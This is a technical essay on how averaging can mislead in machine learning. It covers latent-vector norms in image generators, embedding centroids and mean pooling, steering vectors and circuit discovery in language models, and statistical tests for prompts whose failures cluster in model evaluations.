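Many image generators train on random latent vectors whose $d$ entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The length of such a vector is

$$\|x\|=\sqrt{x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2}$$

If a vector has $d$ independent standard normal entries, each squared entry has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. Taking the square root divides small deviations by about $2\sqrt d$. The length is therefore close to $\sqrt d$, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 however large $d$ is. In 100 dimensions, nearly all such vectors have a length between 8 and 12. *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak, 2018) compares this thin shell to a soap bubble. The centre has the highest probability density, but the region around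 it is so small that random draws almost never land there.

If someone averages $K$ independent vectors, each entry of the average has variance $1/K$, and the length shrinks to about $\sqrt{d/K}$.

| Vectors averaged | Typical length in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 2 |

White (2016) points out in *Sampling Generative Networks* that even the midpoint of two vectors is more than four standard deviations shorter than a typical vector. The decoder has had almost no training on inputs this short.

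Leśniak and colleagues prove that every distribution with a mean has this problem, unless all its draws are identical. If the average of two independent draws had the same distribution as one draw, so would the average of four, eight, sixteen and so on. But averages of more and more draws converge to the mean, so every draw would have to equal the mean. The proof doesn't apply to the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, and averages of independent Cauchy draws do have the same distribution as a single draw. Leśniak and colleagues therefore tried training an image generator on Cauchy draws, but the distribution often produces extreme values, and some of the resulting images were unusable.

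### Restoring the length

White's repair is spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two vectors instead of a straight line. If $\theta$ is the angle between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the point a fraction $t$ of the way along is

$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,x_1+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,x_2$$

Independent vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so both weights at the midpoint are about 0.71 instead of 0.5, which brings the length back to 10. Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, object that long arcs often pass through images that have little to do with either end. If the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, a tiny change in one can also make the arc take a completely different path.

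For more than two vectors, *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues, 2017) divides the weighted average by the square root of the sum of the squared weights if the latent entries are normally distributed with mean 0. If the entries are uniformly distributed, it uses a different formula that adjusts each entry of the average to restore the original distribution. The paper tests these corrections on four image datasets, two with each distribution, using the Inception score, which is high when a classifier recognises clear and varied content. Plain averages of two vectors lowered the score by 4% to 17%, and averages of four lowered it by 7% to 29%, but the corrections eliminated the loss.

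The largest losses were for faces, even though Agustsson and colleagues could barely see a difference between faces from plain and rescaled interpolation. Perhaps each face still looked acceptable but the set had become less varied, which also lowers the score.

Norm-aware optimisation, from Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, searches for a path whose points all have likely lengths. With $P(r)$ as the probability density of length $r$, the cost of a path $\gamma$ is

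$$-\int_\gamma \log P(\|\gamma\|)\,ds$$

The distance between two vectors is the lowest total penalty of any path between them. The centroid of several vectors is the point with the smallest total distance to them. A computer has to find this point by trial and adjustment, starting from the plain average.

Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, use a formula instead. Suppose the latent vectors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let $y=\sum_k w_kx_k$ be any weighted combination of them. It has mean $\alpha\mu$ and covariance $\beta\Sigma$, where $\alpha=\sum_k w_k$ and $\beta=\sum_k w_k^2$. The transformation

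$$z=\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\right)\mu+\frac{y}{\sqrt\beta}$$

gives $z$ the original mean and covariance. When $\mu=0$, this is the same as Agustsson and colleagues' rule for normally distributed entries. For an equal average of $K$ vectors it multiplies the average by $\sqrt K$, which takes the length of a ten-vector average from 3.2 back to 10.

The formula assumes that the vectors are independent. The average of ten copies of one vector is that same vector, which already has the right length, but the formula would stretch it to a length of 31.6. Latent vectors recovered from similar photographs could have a milder version of this problem.

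### Do the repairs work?

Samuel et al. and Bodin et al. both ran Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, backwards to find latent vectors for photographs of the same kind of object. They then generated an image from the centroid of several vectors and checked whether a classifier still recognised the object.

| Centroid | Recognised, Samuel and colleagues | Recognised, Bodin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
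| Plain average | 0% | 0.3% |
| Average rescaled to the likeliest length | 28.0% | 44.6% |
| Norm-aware optimisation | 67.2% | 44.0% |
| Bodin and colleagues' transformation | | 46.3% |

The plain average fails in both studies, but norm-aware optimisation has a large advantage only in the study that introduced it. Bodin and colleagues suspect that the earlier study used too few steps to recover the latent vectors. When they cut their number of steps from 400 to one, the score for norm-aware optimisation rose to 57.7%. The resulting images were the original photographs laid over one another. The classifier could recognise them, but they did not look like real photographs.

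The differences among the three repairs in Bodin and colleagues' main test are small enough to be due to chance. Each percentage comes from 1,250 centroids and has a standard error of about 1.4 points. For this model, their transformation and simple rescaling give vectors in exactly the same direction, so large differences would be surprising.

Overall accuracy also hides worse results on rare objects. In another experiment by Samuel and colleagues, norm-aware centroids produced recognisable images 52.2% of the time overall. The rate was 56.8% for the objects most common in the training data and 41.1% for the rarest. With simple rescaling, the rate was 45.3% for the most common objects and 20.1% for the rarest.

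### A likely length can still decode to nonsense

Bodin and colleagues showed that restoring the length is not enough. Latent vectors in Stable Diffusion 2.1 have 36,864 entries, so their usual length is about 192. A vector of all 1s has the same length and probability density as a typical random vector. When they gave the model a constant vector of the most likely length, it failed to generate a realistic image, but a random vector rescaled to that length worked normally. Stable Diffusion 3 gave the same result.

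Faults in a few entries can also make generation fail. In another test, they multiplied a random 1% of a valid vector's entries by five, then rescaled the whole vector to have mean 0 and variance 1. The resulting vector had a normal length, but generation from it failed.

They recommend using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether a vector's entries follow the expected bell curve. The test distinguished all nine kinds of faulty vector they tried from real random draws. But it ignores the order of the entries, so sorting a valid vector from its smallest entry to its largest wouldn't change the result, even though the sorted vector would look nothing like random noise.

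A representation that passes every statistical test still might not produce a good image. White warns of "dead zones", regions that random draws can reach but the decoder has not learned to use.

Averaging more vectors also makes the average less similar to each one. The average of $K$ independent vectors of similar length has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt K$ to each of them, which is an angle of about 45° for two vectors, 72° for ten and 78° for 25. Rescaling the average doesn't change these angles. The low similarity may help explain why Bodin and colleagues often got blurred or distorted images from centroids of ten or 25 vectors, whichever method they used.

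### When a straight line works well enough

Interpolating between vectors in a straight line causes little trouble when they are already similar. In 100 dimensions, the midpoint of two vectors of length 10 that are 30° apart has a length of 9.7, well within the normal range.

Straight-line averages can also work with few latent dimensions, where the shell of latent vectors is thick compared with its radius. Kilcher and colleagues got satisfactory faces this way, but quality fell quickly as they added dimensions. When they trained a generator on a different distribution that put more vectors near the centre, straight lines worked in high dimensions too. The midpoints tended to be common-looking faces, facing straight ahead, with few unusual features. An average can therefore be valid for the decoder and still lose what was distinctive about its inputs.

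Some decoders can also produce recognisable images from vectors unlike those they were trained on. Leśniak and colleagues trained DCGAN, an early image generator, on faces. It produced noisy but face-like images from vectors near the empty centre of the 200-dimensional shell of training vectors. It did so only late in training, so they suggest that failures in earlier work may have come from weak models or from stopping too soon. But images from inside the shell were clearly less diverse than ordinary ones, so checking a few acceptable faces would not reveal everything lost by using shorter vectors.

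### When the average falls between clusters

The average of two representations can also represent something different from both, regardless of its length. Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, trained a model of handwritten digits with only two latent dimensions. A straight line between two digits in that space can pass through clusters of other digits, so its midpoint may be a clear digit that neither end represents.

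Suppose a language model answers a question 100 times, and an embedding model turns each answer into a vector of length 1. The vectors form two tight clusters, A and B, at right angles. We could summarize them with the centroid of all 100 vectors, with the medoid, which is the vector with the smallest total distance to the others, or with one centroid for each cluster.

| Summary | 98 answers in A, two in B | 50 answers in each |
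|---|---|---|
| Centroid, rescaled to length 1 | 1.2° from A, 88.8° from B | 45° from both |
| Medoid | an answer in A | an answer in A or B |
| One centroid per cluster | A with a 98% share, B with 2% | A and B with 50% each |

In the first case, the centroid describes A well but barely shows that B exists. In the second, it represents neither, and multiplying it by a constant can't help because its direction is wrong.

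The centroid's length before rescaling contains some information about disagreement. For vectors of length 1, the square of that length equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs, counting each vector paired with itself. The length is 0.98 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. But a single cluster whose members are all 11° from its centre also gives 0.98, so you can't detect a 2% minority from the length. Rescaling the centroid to length 1 discards this information.

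The medoid is always one of the actual answers, which makes it safer to show to a user. But like a majority vote, it leaves out a smaller cluster, even one with 49% of the answers.

The medoid, the answer with the smallest total distance to the others, can be an unusual answer. Suppose 99 answers split equally among three clear positions at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and one vague answer lies in the middle, ten units from each corner. The vague answer's total distance to the others is 990, compared with 1,153 for any answer at a corner, so it is the medoid even though 99% of the answers are clear.

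Keeping one centroid per cluster preserves both positions if the clustering method finds both clusters. K-means, a common method, places a chosen number of centroids to minimise the squared distance from each point to its nearest centroid, which doesn't always separate a small cluster. Suppose a 2% cluster lies ten units from the rest, and both clusters have a standard deviation of $s$ perpendicular to the gap. Separating the minority lowers the mean squared distance by $0.02\times0.98\times10^2=1.96$. Splitting both clusters in half along the perpendicular direction lowers it by about $0.64s^2$, which is more if $s$ exceeds 1.75. Minimising squared distance with two centroids would then divide the majority instead of separating the minority, even though the clusters could be more than five standard deviations apart.

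### One vector for a whole document

Text embeddings often involve an average before anyone combines documents. In mean pooling, a model computes a vector $h_t$ for each of a text's $T$ tokens and uses their average as the embedding. If a search system compares it with a query vector $q$ by dot product, the score is

$$q\cdot\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\right)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}q\cdot h_t$$

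The document's score is therefore the mean of its tokens' scores. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains a 20-token passage that answers the query. If those tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the document scores 0.116. A document that scores 0.12 on every token and never answers the query would rank higher.

Real embedding models can reduce this dilution because they mix information between tokens before averaging. Training can also make important information prominent in many token vectors. The arithmetic only describes the effect of pooling on a given set of token vectors, so it doesn't measure how often a particular search engine misses a passage.

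A search engine could store a separate vector for each 20-token passage and score each document by its best-matching passage. In the example, the useful document would then score 0.9 and the other 0.12. This requires 50 vectors per document instead of one, and long documents get more chances to match a query by accident.

Giving each document only one vector limits which groups of documents a query can rank above others, even if the model is perfectly trained. By Radon's theorem, any $d+2$ points in $d$ dimensions can be split into two groups so that some weighted average of the first group equals some weighted average of the second. If a query vector scored every document in the first group above every document in the second, it would also score the first average above the second. The two averages are the same point, so no such query vector exists.

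If four documents lie at the corners of a square, the diagonals share a midpoint, so no query can rank two opposite corners above the other two. With 1,024 dimensions, any collection of 1,026 documents has at least one impossible grouping. Training alone therefore can't make every possible set of search results available. This doesn't show that ordinary searches fail, since the impossible group may be a large, arbitrary set that nobody would want.

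### One vector for many answers

Averaging the embeddings of many sampled answers can hide disagreement even more than the two-cluster example suggests. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share most of their words, and an embedding model may place them close together. If the two dissenting answers are 20° from the other 98, they move the centroid by 0.4°, and ordinary differences in wording could easily move it as far.

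A centroid is also not a readable answer. A developer who wants a combined output might instead return the answer closest to the centroid. That answer has the smallest total squared distance to the others, so this method can discard a correct minority answer, as a majority vote can.

### When is a centroid a good summary?

For some purposes, a centroid loses no necessary information. As with squared error for single numbers, the average squared distance from a set of vectors to any point equals the squared distance from the centroid to that point plus the vectors' spread, meaning their average squared distance from the centroid. The total can therefore be calculated from the centroid and the spread, without the original vectors. The average dot product with any query requires only the centroid.

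A centroid also works well for comparing a new item with a single cluster, even if it would be useless as input to a decoder. In the 100-dimensional shell, two random vectors are usually about 14 units apart, but each is only about ten units from the centre. The centre is therefore closer to a typical member than another member usually is, although no member lies near it.

White used centroids this way to recognise smiles. He subtracted the average latent vector of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones, then scored each face by the dot product of its latent vector with this difference. About half the faces in the dataset were smiling, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. Classifying faces by their scores was 87% accurate with latent vectors from one image model and 68% accurate with those from another.

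When White subtracted the same kind of difference between averages to remove smiles from images, the faces also became more masculine, because 35% of the smiling faces in the dataset were male, compared with 48% of the others. He fixed this by duplicating images until the two groups were balanced, then recomputing the averages.

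## Do averaged activations and attributions hide different mechanisms?

White's smile vector was the difference between two averages. Researchers use the same subtraction to make steering vectors for language models. They add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more requests.

They start with $N$ questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They run the model on question $i$ with each answer attached and record the activations at one layer, $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$. The steering vector is the average difference, which equals the difference between the two averages:

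$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+-a_i^-\right)=\bar a^+-\bar a^-$$

When the model answers a new question, they add $\lambda v$ at the same layer. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative value should suppress the behaviour.

### What a steering vector assumes

Steering adds the same vector $v$ to the activations for every input. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe the ideal case, where the two activations in every pair, $a_i^-$ and $a_i^+$, differ by the same vector and the average difference recovers it exactly. They prove that when the differences vary, using their average as $v$ still minimises the mean squared distance between $a_i^-+v$ and $a_i^+$, just as the mean is the best forecast under squared error. But they point out that it may not be the best vector for each input.

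Suppose the correct shift is one unit to the right for 70% of inputs and one unit to the left for the other 30%. The average is 0.4 units to the right. Steering with this average cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.36 for the majority but raises it from 1 to 1.96 for the minority. The mean error still falls from 1 to 0.84, the lowest possible with a single vector.

The average is still a good choice if only one vector can be used. Im and Li compared the average difference with three other ways of computing a steering vector, testing seven behaviours on a small Llama chat model from 2023. The average difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven, ranging from 62% to 90%.

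### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs instead of average effects. They used 40 datasets of two-option questions and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the intended answer at seven values of the steering multiplier $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line. A negative slope means the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, nearly half the inputs had negative slopes.

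That share alone doesn't show that the model handles the inputs in two different ways. A vector that had a random effect on each input would also reverse about half of them. The distribution of slopes is better evidence. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the slopes often formed two clusters, and in some datasets one cluster was below zero. If half the inputs had a slope of 3 and half −1, the average of 1 would look like a modest success.

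Part of the variation came from the letter attached to the intended answer. Tan and colleagues had assigned A and B at random, so neither letter should have dominated the average, but steering still worked better towards B in one dataset about accepting correction and towards A in one about self-awareness. Balancing the data keeps the difference between the two letters out of the steering vector, but doesn't make the vector work equally well for both. In many datasets, the letters left most of the variation unexplained. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours may be hard to steer because the model treats them as several separate behaviours.

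### When the two sets of activations separate cleanly

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of the same kind. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. These figures count any shift away from the intended answer, even one too small to change the model's choice.

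Two properties of the training activations predicted reliable steering. The first was how cleanly the two sets of activations separated along the line through their averages. Suppose the averages lie at −1 and 1 on this line, and each set follows a normal distribution. About 2% of each set falls on the wrong side of the midpoint if the standard deviation is 0.5, compared with about 31% if it is 2. Steering had larger and more consistent effects on datasets with less overlap.

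The second property was how closely each difference pointed in the same direction as the average difference, measured by cosine similarity. The cosine similarity reported for a whole dataset is also an average, so it can hide a small minority. If 98% of the differences pointed one way and 2% pointed exactly the other way, the average cosine similarity would still be 0.96.

Both properties are useful warnings because they are easy to measure before steering a model. However, they correlate with each other and with steering success, so the results don't establish what causes the failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis released publicly in 2026, reports the same two predictors, but it uses the same 36 datasets and model, so it isn't an independent replication. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction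 approximates the model's representation of the behaviour well.

Steering vectors that point in different directions can also work about equally well. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same examples using seven prompt formats. The cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet all seven formats worked on average and none was clearly best.

### How researchers find a circuit

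Steering changes a behaviour without showing how the model produces it. To study how it does, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a task. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks. A connection carries one component's output to a later component.

One common task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual procedure has five steps:

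1. Write an altered version of each prompt that removes the information needed for the answer. Here, another name replaces the second "John".
2. Score each connection on each example. The researchers replace the value that the connection carries with its value from the altered prompt, and measure how far this lowers the logit of the right answer relative to the wrong one. This score is the connection's attribution. Large models have about a million connections, so researchers usually estimate the scores from gradients.
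3. Average each connection's scores over all the examples.
4. Keep the connections with the highest averages and use the values from the altered prompts for all the others.
5. Test whether this circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the full model's behaviour on new examples.

If $m$ is the average logit advantage of the right answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

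where $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with the altered values on every connection. A faithfulness of 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the altered baseline. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and it can fall below 0.

The averaging in step 3 can discard important connections. Consider four connections:

| Connection | Scores on individual examples | Average score | Average ignoring signs |
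|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1 on half, −1 on half | 0 | 1 |
| Q | +1 on half, 0 on half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | +1 on 2%, 0 on the rest | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| S | +0.1 on all | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A two-connection circuit would contain Q and S but not P. P affects every example more than S does, but its average effect is zero because it helps on half of them and hurts on the other half. The faithfulness test could also fail to detect that P is missing. If the effects of the connections add up, removing P lowers the right answer's advantage by 1 on half the examples and raises it by 1 on the rest, so $m$ doesn't change.

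Averaging the absolute values of the scores would keep P, but it would also favour connections whose scores only fluctuate at random, because those fluctuations would no longer cancel. It would still lose R, which is essential to a few examples and irrelevant to the others.

### One faithful circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this procedure on examples that need different mechanisms. They mixed arithmetic prompts, such as "10 + 50 =", with entity-binding prompts, in which the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, then says what box D contains.

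They found three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, one from 600 arithmetic examples, one from 600 entity-binding examples and one from 300 of each. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

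The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. But the two single-task circuits barely worked on each other's examples, or made things worse. Someone who had only the mixed circuit and its faithfulness scores might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the other two. It shared 15% of its connections with the arithmetic circuit alone, 55% with the entity-binding circuit alone and 28% with both. The remaining 2% appeared in neither. As with connection Q in the toy example, a connection's average halves when half the examples don't need it, but it can still be high enough for the connection to be included in the circuit.

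The mixed circuit accurately shows which connections are enough for both tasks, but it would be a mistake to interpret it as a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested with this scoring method, and in seven of nine with a cruder gradient method. One exception was the same mixture of arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. The circuit found from entity binding alone scored 0.49 with the gradient method, so mixing the examples lost most of the entity-binding mechanism.

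They also varied the proportions in steps of ten percentage points. In the much smaller GPT-2, once the task of choosing the right name supplied 30% of the examples, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on that task as the task's own circuit. These tests don't show what happens to a mechanism that only 1% or 2% of examples use. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may recover only part of such a mechanism, as the toy example suggests.

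### Different circuits within one task

A researcher would rarely mix arithmetic and entity binding by accident, but could more easily put examples under one task name without knowing that the model handles them differently. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence or replacing names with letters.

They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the target variant's own circuit by more than a noise threshold.

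| Task | Transferred both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Sequence continuation showed no failures at all.

One-way transfer was by far the most common result. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a list of eight objects in eight boxes and asked about one of them. On questions about the eighth object, the first object's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the eighth object's own circuit. On questions about the first object, the eighth object's circuit scored 1.22, compared with 0.80 for the first object's own circuit.

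Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Alternatively, the procedure may have found a better circuit for one variant than for the other. On passive sentences in GPT-2, the circuit found from passive sentences had a faithfulness of 0.52, while a circuit found from active sentences that name the giver first scored 0.85. The noise threshold doesn't account for this possibility because it covers only the choice of test examples, not the examples used to find the circuit.

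The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms. They include the change from names to letters in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Other failures were much smaller. In one direction of an entity-binding pair, the transferred circuit scored 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the target's own circuit, a gap barely above the noise threshold.

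### Grouping examples before averaging

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the examples before averaging their scores. They then run the usual procedure on each group, which gives one circuit per group. This is similar to keeping one centroid per cluster instead of averaging all the representations.

To form the groups, they list the connections with the largest absolute scores on each example. They compress each example's list to 20 numbers and cluster the examples with k-means. On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task, although the method had no task labels.

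Clustering was less successful within a task. It largely separated the variants in all seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. For four of the seven, the circuits found from the clusters also clearly worked on different variants. Circuits from random groups of the same examples did so for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

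These within-task tests also gave the method the correct number of variants, because the automatic rule for choosing the number created too many clusters. Someone who doesn't know how many mechanisms there are couldn't supply that number.

Ignoring signs also hides whether a connection helps or hurts. Connection P has a large score on every example, so the method could separate the two halves only if other connections differed between them.

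Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms. A researcher still has to work out what the examples in a cluster have in common and test whether the model processes them differently from examples in other clusters.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the opposite mistake is also possible, because circuits that look different can share one mechanism. The researchers gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task. A model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data.

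They found three circuits in every model for each of four frequency bands and a control mixture, 75 circuits in total. Their method removes a connection if cutting it barely changes the model's output, instead of ranking connections by average score.

In the largest model, circuits for words in different frequency bands, from rare to common, differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches within the same band. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.366 across bands and 0.385 within a band, where 1 means identical sets of connections and 0 means no connections in common.

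Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections that appeared for only one band to the core that all five conditions shared. If the connections found only for rare words, for example, belonged to a mechanism for rare words, adding them would help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, adding the band-specific connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

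Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. They suggest that the model has several routes that can do the same work, and that small differences in the examples determine which one the search keeps. They acknowledge that confirming the routes are redundant in the model itself would require further tests that cut several circuits at once.

Keeping the connections found in most of the repeated circuit searches raised accuracy by about five points. This vote removes chance differences between searches, but it could also remove a real mechanism that only a few examples depend on.

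To check that their test could detect two mechanisms, the researchers also trained small models to answer either by copying from the prompt or from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, cutting the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and cutting the feed-forward blocks did the reverse. Circuits for the two rules had an average overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

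This shows that the method can distinguish two very different mechanisms, but not that it would distinguish two that share most of their connections, as many of the entity-binding circuits do.

### A test to decide between the two readings

The two papers are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues changed the form of the problem. Both treat failed transfer as better evidence than low overlap that mechanisms differ. Rai and colleagues' results support this. Circuits that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45, but even circuits found from two halves of the same variant reached only 0.58.

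Transfer doesn't show that a circuit has only one mechanism, because a circuit that contains two will also work on both kinds of example, as the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding did. To tell whether there are one or two, a researcher has to find out whether the connections specific to one kind of example are needed only for that kind.

Suppose the two kinds are sentences with names and sentences with letters. The researcher would find several circuits for each kind from fresh examples, identify the connections that recur for only one kind, and then cut those connections in the full model.

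| Test | If there are two mechanisms | If there is one mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Use a names circuit on new sentences with names | Works | Works |
| Use a names circuit on sentences with letters | Fails | Works about as well |
| Cut the connections that recur only for names | Harms names much more than letters | Harms both about equally, or neither |
| Cut the connections that recur only for letters | Harms letters much more than names | Harms both about equally, or neither |

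The repeated searches matter because a single circuit may be unusually good or bad. If cutting the connections harms neither kind of sentence, the model may be using a backup route, so the researcher should also try cutting several circuits together. If only one of the two cuts is selective, one kind of sentence probably needs everything the other needs, plus something extra. That could explain some of the 86 one-way pairs.

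When researchers test a circuit on its own, they should keep only the selected connections. Many studies instead keep every output of any component in the circuit, which lets information through connections that the search didn't choose. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

Another test is to replace the model's internal state on one kind of example with its state on the other and see whether the output follows. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this between frequency bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time. But they made the swaps at the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last or close to it in most of the models. By then a model has nearly finished computing its answer, and two different mechanisms could well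 store that answer in the same form. The swap is therefore weaker evidence for a single mechanism than the transfer results.

Rai and colleagues have shown that transfer fails in both directions for GPT-2's names and letters. Repeating the searches and cutting each set of recurring connections in the full model would show whether these failures reflect two mechanisms or two incomplete circuits.

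## How can a minority already present in the sample be detected?

Rai and colleagues grouped their examples before averaging, because an average over all of them could merge two mechanisms. Ordinary test results also need grouping before they are averaged. If the unusual outputs are already in the sample, a tester can find them without generating more, as long as someone saved the individual results.

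Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts 20 times each and 100 of the 2,000 outputs fail, an average failure rate of 5%. If every prompt fails 5% of the time, the chance that a prompt has no failures in 20 runs is $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36, so about 36 prompts will have none. If five prompts always fail and the others never do, 95 will have none.

| Failures in 20 samples | Every prompt fails 5% of the time | Failure rates vary moderately | Five prompts always fail |
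|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8 prompts | 57.5 prompts | 95 prompts |
| 1 | 37.7 | 18.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 1.6 | 8.3 | 5 |

The first two columns of counts are expected values.

### Testing whether failures are concentrated

Failures are overdispersed when they vary more between prompts than chance alone would produce. To test for this, the tester counts the failures $x_i$ on each of $M$ prompts, works out the overall failure rate $\hat p$, and calculates

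$$X^2=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{(x_i-n\hat p)^2}{n\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples per prompt. If all prompts share one failure rate, $X^2$ is about $M-1$, which is 99 here, and it exceeds 123 only about 5% of the time. With five prompts that always fail, it is 2,000.

The 5% threshold is only a rough approximation when the expected number of failures per prompt is as low as one. A safer method is to shuffle the 100 failures among the 2,000 outputs several thousand times, recalculate $X^2$ each time, and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. Both methods assume that the samples for a prompt are independent. If a server fault spoils a batch of 20 outputs from the same prompt, the result will wrongly suggest that the prompt caused the failures.

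The beta-binomial model estimates how much the prompts differ. It assumes that each prompt has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the mean probability is $\mu$, the number of failures on a prompt has variance

$$n\mu(1-\mu)\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two samples for the same prompt. It is 0 if all prompts have the same failure rate, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. The tester can estimate it as $\left(\frac{X^2}{M-1}-1\right)/(n-1)$. The middle column of the table uses $\rho=0.1$, which gives the prompts' failure rates a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

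The standard error of the average also depends on $\rho$. If all prompts fail equally often, the standard error of the 5% average is about 0.5 points. If the 100 prompts are a random sample from a larger set and each prompt either always fails or never fails, it is about 2.2 points, because the 2,000 outputs contain only as much information as 100.

Broadwater and Broadwater's results show how large the effect can be. Qwen failed on 7.5% of outputs in their short run. If every AIRBench prompt had shared that rate, Qwen would have failed at least once in five generations on about 1,838 of the 5,694 prompts, but it did so on only 771.

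With 20 samples per prompt, $X^2$ can detect fairly small differences in failure rate if they involve many prompts. If half the prompts fail 2% of the time and half fail 8%, the expected value of $X^2$ is about 135, so it exceeds the threshold more often than not. It would also usually detect a single prompt that fails half the time. But a single prompt that fails 20% of the time would be hard to detect, because it would typically fail four times in 20, and one or two prompts would do that by chance even if every prompt had a 5% failure rate.

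Neither $X^2$ nor $\rho$ identifies the prompts responsible, so the tester still has to sort the prompts by number of failures. The beta distribution can also fit badly when there are three separate groups of prompts that never, sometimes and always fail, because it can peak at 0 and 1 but not also in between.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

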